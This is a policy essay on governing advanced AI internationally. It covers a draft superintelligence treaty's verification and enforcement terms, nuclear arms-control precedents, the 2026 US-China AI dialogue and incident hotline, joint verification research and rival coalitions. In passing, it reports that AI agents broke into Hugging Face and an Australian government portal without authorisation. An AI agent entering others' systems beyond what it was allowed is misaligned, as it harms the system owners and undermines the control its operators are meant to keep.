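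The research ban would be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Officials would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But, as the draft's commentary acknowledges, a small group with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. Governments could also use the monitoring of scientists' jobs for repression. One reply is that an unchecked race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, but that will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

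Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign as one. The draft cites a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories. Taiwan might still object to Chinese officials inspecting its most valuable industry, and would probably insist on staff from the Technical Body instead.

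Inspections of suspected secret sites follow the chemical weapons model, except that the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Under the OPCW's rule, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The draft lets any party request an inspection and requires the host to open the site within 24 hours, but China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to rely heavily on its own spies, satellites and informants to watch the other. The draft would be stronger if an inspection went ahead unless every Council member opposed it.

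The same problem affects the response to a violation. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes. Since the Council acts by consensus, it could take these steps against a smaller country, but not against the United States or China without that country's consent.

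A party with credible evidence may also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. It must treat them as a last resort, keep them proportionate, and state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the party that acted could again block the verdict if it has a seat. The draft bases this permission on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though many lawyers dispute that the right covers a strike against a danger that has not yet materialised. The promise not to retaliate would be very hard to keep if one nuclear power bombed another's data centre.

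Withdrawal requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large computing clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This goes beyond the withdrawal terms in earlier arms control treaties. A government determined enough to leave might well refuse to comply, and the other members would again have to rely on sanctions and force.

### How far the nuclear comparison helps

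Zelikow and colleagues doubt universal controls because of the poor record of past treaties, though they rate the nuclear agreements as mixed. Belfield replies that most assessments regard the IAEA as remarkably successful at agreeing on safeguards and monitoring breaches of them. Both judgements can be right, depending on what the controls were meant to achieve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, though it did not stop North Korea. An AI agency that did as well at slowing the spread of dangerous models would be worth having. But the draft superintelligence agreement is meant to prevent even one violation from succeeding, and the nuclear record fails that standard. The objection from Zelikow and colleagues is therefore much stronger against the draft than against Belfield's agency.

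They also object that arms control is slow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of them support this point. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead. According to one account in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI.

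Between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up a national monopoly on the atomic bomb. If a shock created a similar opportunity for AI, governments could use it only if the tools for checking compliance already existed. Research into secure chip meters takes years but needs no treaty, so the kind of coalition Zelikow and colleagues want could pay for it now.

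Critics in Hatz's review raise further differences. AI has many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the danger, and it is software. Belfield answers the last point by arguing that training a frontier model takes expensive machines and a great deal of power, which inspectors can find. That is a good answer for training, but not for what comes afterwards. Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied, and anyone who obtains a copy can send it abroad like any other file.

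Belfield expects evidence from the testing institutes to narrow governments' disagreement about the danger of AI. This has become harder since the American office stopped publishing its results.

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and examples of failed designs to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence is modest and reasonable, but it does not show that an "IAEA for AI" would work. For verification, the most useful part of the comparison is the control of physical inputs, which several works in the review also recommend.

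### Detecting a violation in time to stop it

Detection helps only if the other states can act before the violator finishes. If *D* is the time needed to detect a violation, *P* the time to agree on a response, *A* the time for the response to take effect and *T* the time the violator needs, then stopping it requires:

D + P + A < T

The IAEA plans its inspections around how quickly a state could turn diverted nuclear material into bomb parts. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could convert the metal or oxide within weeks.

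Under the draft agreement, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. The accused state would have five days to explain itself and 24 hours to open the site, which would use up half of that time even if the other states noticed the cluster on the first day and the Council agreed at once. The limit is low enough that a model trained up to it should not yet be dangerous, and a run ten times larger would take the same cluster about four months. But *T* shrinks as training methods improve, which is another reason the draft includes a research ban.

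Governments could lengthen *T* by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They mention other ways to shorten *A*, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or putting important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political rather than technical.

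Military strikes can destroy equipment but leave inspectors less able to account for what remains. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach, and the United States joined nine days later. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors left the country without having established what had happened to its enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre would raise a similar problem if a copy of the model weights existed elsewhere.

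Milder responses are more useful early on, when the evidence is weak and a mistake would do serious harm. An inspector can order a pause in a declared training run, and a cloud company can suspend a customer's account within hours. Both can reverse the measure if the suspicion proves wrong. Neither measure works on a hidden cluster that its owner controls, so governments would still need to agree on a procedure for sanctions before they had a suspect.

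## Dealing with China and with states outside the coalition

A coalition has no right to inspect a country that hasn't joined, and it can't order that country's companies to stop training a model. It can still make narrower agreements with outsiders to warn each other of accidents, do joint technical research, contribute to the same scientific reports, or settle what the outsider would have to do to join. Warnings need the least trust, because each side decides what to tell the other. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, but the official statements from their autumn summits do not define the incidents it would cover.

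### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format under President Biden. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed AI again in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two teams, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

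After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI" in its own text.

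On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go well beyond a hotline, because it concerns how each country tests its own companies' models.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The Chinese foreign ministry's account adds that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges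 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted.

In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was much narrower, but each government could cite the text to the other.

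Bessent also described the new understanding in two ways that would lead to different rules. One would require humans to take part in every military decision that uses AI, including a drone's choice of target. The other would require them to approve only "major" operations, which would probably let the drone choose alone. Neither version defines involvement, so an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike could count as involved while having little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

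| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Details made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | One round in September, the next scheduled for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | A channel for AI incidents | The summit texts give no definition of an incident and no deadline |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of practices | Not in the summit accounts | None |
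| Military use | Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement | Xi says AI must stay under human control | No text, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, finds no explanation of how it would work |

The talks have continued despite considerable friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Xi nonetheless met Trump at the airport, and the two sides kept preparing the next round of talks on AI. Bessent sees no contradiction between competing with China and negotiating with it. He told his interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their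 lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that human control of military operations had nothing to do with competition.

Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks gets the AI talks senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs or gallium could then delay them. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariff cuts and the trade truce.

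### What a warning between rivals has to contain

In 2026, American AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and an Australian government portal. A similar agent in a Chinese power company's network would be more dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how the US or China would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

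Moscow and Washington used their hotline for this kind of reassurance. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet leaders over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet officers could watch the aircraft to check this. They would have found it much harder to tell what a piece of software was designed to do.

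A bare message of reassurance is therefore weak evidence, since a government that really was attacking might send the same one. Suppose officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker would send the message and *i* the chance that an innocent government would. Once the message arrives, the chance that they face an attack is:

P = a / (a + i)

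If *i* is 95 per cent and *a* is 60 per cent, the message lowers the chance of an attack only from 50 to 39 per cent. The message could also contain the means to stop the agent, such as the addresses of its servers and the command that shuts it down. An attacker would give that away much less often. If *a* falls to 10 per cent, the chance of an attack falls to about 10 per cent. I made these numbers up, but in general a useful warning through the channel gives the other side something it can check or use.

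The two governments also have to decide which incidents to report. One model is the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster and which both countries have accepted. It requires a state to give notice at once of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect safety in another country, and to give the accident's time, place and type. For AI, the two governments could report cases in which an agent enters someone else's system without authorisation, the same trigger as in a reporting duty for companies. That would leave out most failures inside a company's laboratory, which neither government would want to report to a rival.

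Chinese negotiators seem to want firm obligations. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on people close to the talks. It proposed that the November round settle which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what they must share and what happens if one of them fails to do so. It also called for a common definition of a major risk. According to the commentary, the two sides ran out of time for such specifics in September.

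I doubt that penalties for late warnings would help, because a government that fears punishment for reporting late has a reason not to report at all. A deadline is more useful, but it can only start once the government knows about the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's break-in at the Australian portal, and American practices for reporting such incidents are voluntary. Neither government can promise the other a prompt warning until it requires its own companies to report incidents to it.

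Political disputes can also close a channel just when it is needed. China suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Regular contact between junior officials might make a suspension less likely, or at least less complete. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for "a habit of talking" before anything goes wrong. The two militaries already have some regular contact. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*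 (2026).

With a bilateral channel, Washington could tell Beijing about a runaway agent before it told allies such as London and Tokyo, and might consider itself bound to keep the exchange secret. A coalition should agree in advance to tell all its members about any warning that one of them sends to an outsider. Warnings from China are harder to share, because China would probably disclose less if it expected every message to reach ten governments. Members could agree to tell each other about the danger and the precautions without naming the source.

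### Research that rivals can do together

Joint research needs more trust than a hotline, since scientists learn from working with each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the danger depends heavily on the subject. They consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, and find that research on verification and work on shared protocols may be suitable for rivals.

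Verification is a promising area for cooperation because both sides need the results and neither can produce them alone. An American meter that measures the size of a training run is useless in a treaty if Chinese engineers suspect that it also copies the model. If engineers from both countries design the meter together, each side can check it for hidden functions. The engineers learn how to measure a training run, which does little to help either country train a better model. The main risk is that a partner also learns how to fool the meter, so it would have to be hard to cheat even for someone who knows exactly how it works.

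The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US government did not trust the remote methods for estimating the size of Soviet explosions. Scientists from each country therefore took instruments to the other's test site, in Nevada and in what is now Kazakhstan, and measured an explosion there. They compared methods without exchanging weapon designs. In 1990 the governments agreed on new rules for checking compliance, and the treaty came into force that year, sixteen years after it was signed.

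An AI version could be much cheaper. Each side could train a small, harmless model in a monitored data centre while visitors from the other side tried to estimate the size of the run. The hosts could then try to hide part of it. If the visitors kept failing, both governments would learn that the method was not ready for a treaty without giving up anything valuable.

| Joint work | What both sides gain | What could go wrong | A sensible limit |
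|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Tools that both can trust | A partner learns to evade them | Share designs and trials, keep real sites out |
| Protocols, such as incident formats | Faster warnings, fewer misunderstandings | Little technical risk; governments may only pretend to comply | Publish them for any state to use |
| Testing of released models | A check on each other's results | Detailed methods show how to misuse a model | Share general methods and scores, withhold dangerous questions |
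| Testing of unreleased models | Earlier warning | Secrets and new attack methods leak | Keep this inside the coalition |

Only the table's judgements on verification and protocols follow Bucknall and colleagues; the limits are my own. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would fall between the second and third rows. Officials could safely compare when a developer must test, how long a test should last and who sees the result, but they should be much more careful about discussing how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That is a good subject for rivals because they can compare these duties without opening their companies' models to each other.

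China also needs an institution to represent it. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research centres launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, and its mandate is less clear than that of Britain's AISI. American officials may reasonably ask whether it can speak for the government or get Chinese companies to cooperate.

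### Bodies open to every state

Most countries have no frontier developer and would not be part of a channel between the United States and China. They can take part in organisations that have more members than a coalition but far less access to models.

China's main initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China and 28 other states founded it a year later, without the United States. The Chinese proposal was mostly about cooperation on innovation, access to AI for developing countries, and coordination of rules and standards. It did not include a right to inspect models or penalise companies, so WAICO cannot at present do the work of a testing institute or an inspectorate. These terms suit a government that wants many members quickly, and the offer of access to AI appeals to poorer states.

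The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's risks and benefits. Its reports must inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties, with its first two sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can require anything of states or companies.

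The General Assembly created both bodies without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against approving the panel's members. China was among the 117 states that voted in favour. American scientists can still contribute, but the US government, which has the best access to frontier models, has little wish to help the panel.

On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi's visit to Washington began, more than 20 leaders called for states to explore an AI institution within the UN framework. The call commits nobody to a particular design, so the hard questions about votes, money and access to companies remain. An appeal issued in Paris on 9 November also doesn't bind any government. On 19 November, Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

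These bodies can still be useful to a coalition. The scientific panel, for instance, depends on published research, but the most important evidence on frontier models is usually secret. Coalition members could give the panel their general findings on each model once it is on sale. This would give the panel better evidence and let states outside the coalition judge whether the coalition's warnings were sound. Members would have to accept that scientists from rival countries might disagree with them in public.

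### Do coalitions delay universal rules?

Critics of a coalition expect the excluded states to form their own. Once two groups exist, each writes standards that favour its own companies, and officials in both have reason to defend those standards. Smaller states then have to choose one group or follow both sets of rules. Jordan Ryan objects that global dangers need global rules. This raises another worry, that members of a strong coalition may feel safe enough to stop negotiating with everyone else.

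Supporters reply that nobody can write good universal rules for a technology that hardly anyone knows how to test. A small group can try out methods, find out which ones fail and offer the rest to others, and it can act before every government agrees. They argue that waiting for a universal body would leave the world without rules or expertise.

The history of cybercrime law supports both sides. The Council of Europe opened its Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, after drafting it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Russia refused to sign, partly because the convention lets police reach some data in another country without asking that country's government. Russia then campaigned for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The United States was not among the states that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The smaller group's treaty had therefore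 helped to provoke a rival one, and a universal text came only 23 years later. But about 80 countries had joined the Budapest Convention in the meantime, and the UN negotiators borrowed heavily from it.

Financial regulation went better. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it began with 16 members. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed themselves to its standards, mostly through regional bodies, and China became a full member in 2007 after two years as an observer. The Task Force published its standards and judged its own members by them, so outsiders could see what they had to do. It could also put pressure on countries that did not comply, because banks avoid places on its lists. A joint AI body would have similar leverage only if access to chips or models depended on its findings.

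Events in 2026 partly support the critics. China and its partners founded WAICO seven months after the first Pax Silica declaration, and Beijing condemned the November signing as the work of a closed grouping. But Li Qiang had proposed WAICO in July 2025, before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO cannot have begun as a response to it. It may have been a response to American chip controls, which date from 2022. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, so they are not mutually exclusive.

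Pax Silica also did not prevent talks between the United States and China. The two countries agreed on the incident channel nine months after Pax Silica was launched, and Xi hosted Trump four days after ten members had signed its security declaration. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to approve such talks. If Chan is right, a strong position can make a government more willing to negotiate, at least about hotlines. He thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

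The evidence from 2026 for the supporters' case is weaker than it should be. The Network's members did agree on guidance for testing, which any country can use. But the American office stopped publishing its test results, and the American government withheld new models from Britain for weeks. A coalition that does not share expertise among its own members is unlikely to be training other countries. The clearest obstacle to universal rules was the American government's dislike of them, which would remain even if every coalition disbanded.

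Beijing's complaints in November concerned chips and supply chains, where one side's security is directly the other side's loss, but shared testing of models takes nothing from China. A coalition that wants wider rules to remain possible should therefore run its testing separately from its export controls, and publish the format of its incident reports and its conditions for joining. It could also offer to exchange warnings with any government, including China's, without setting other conditions.
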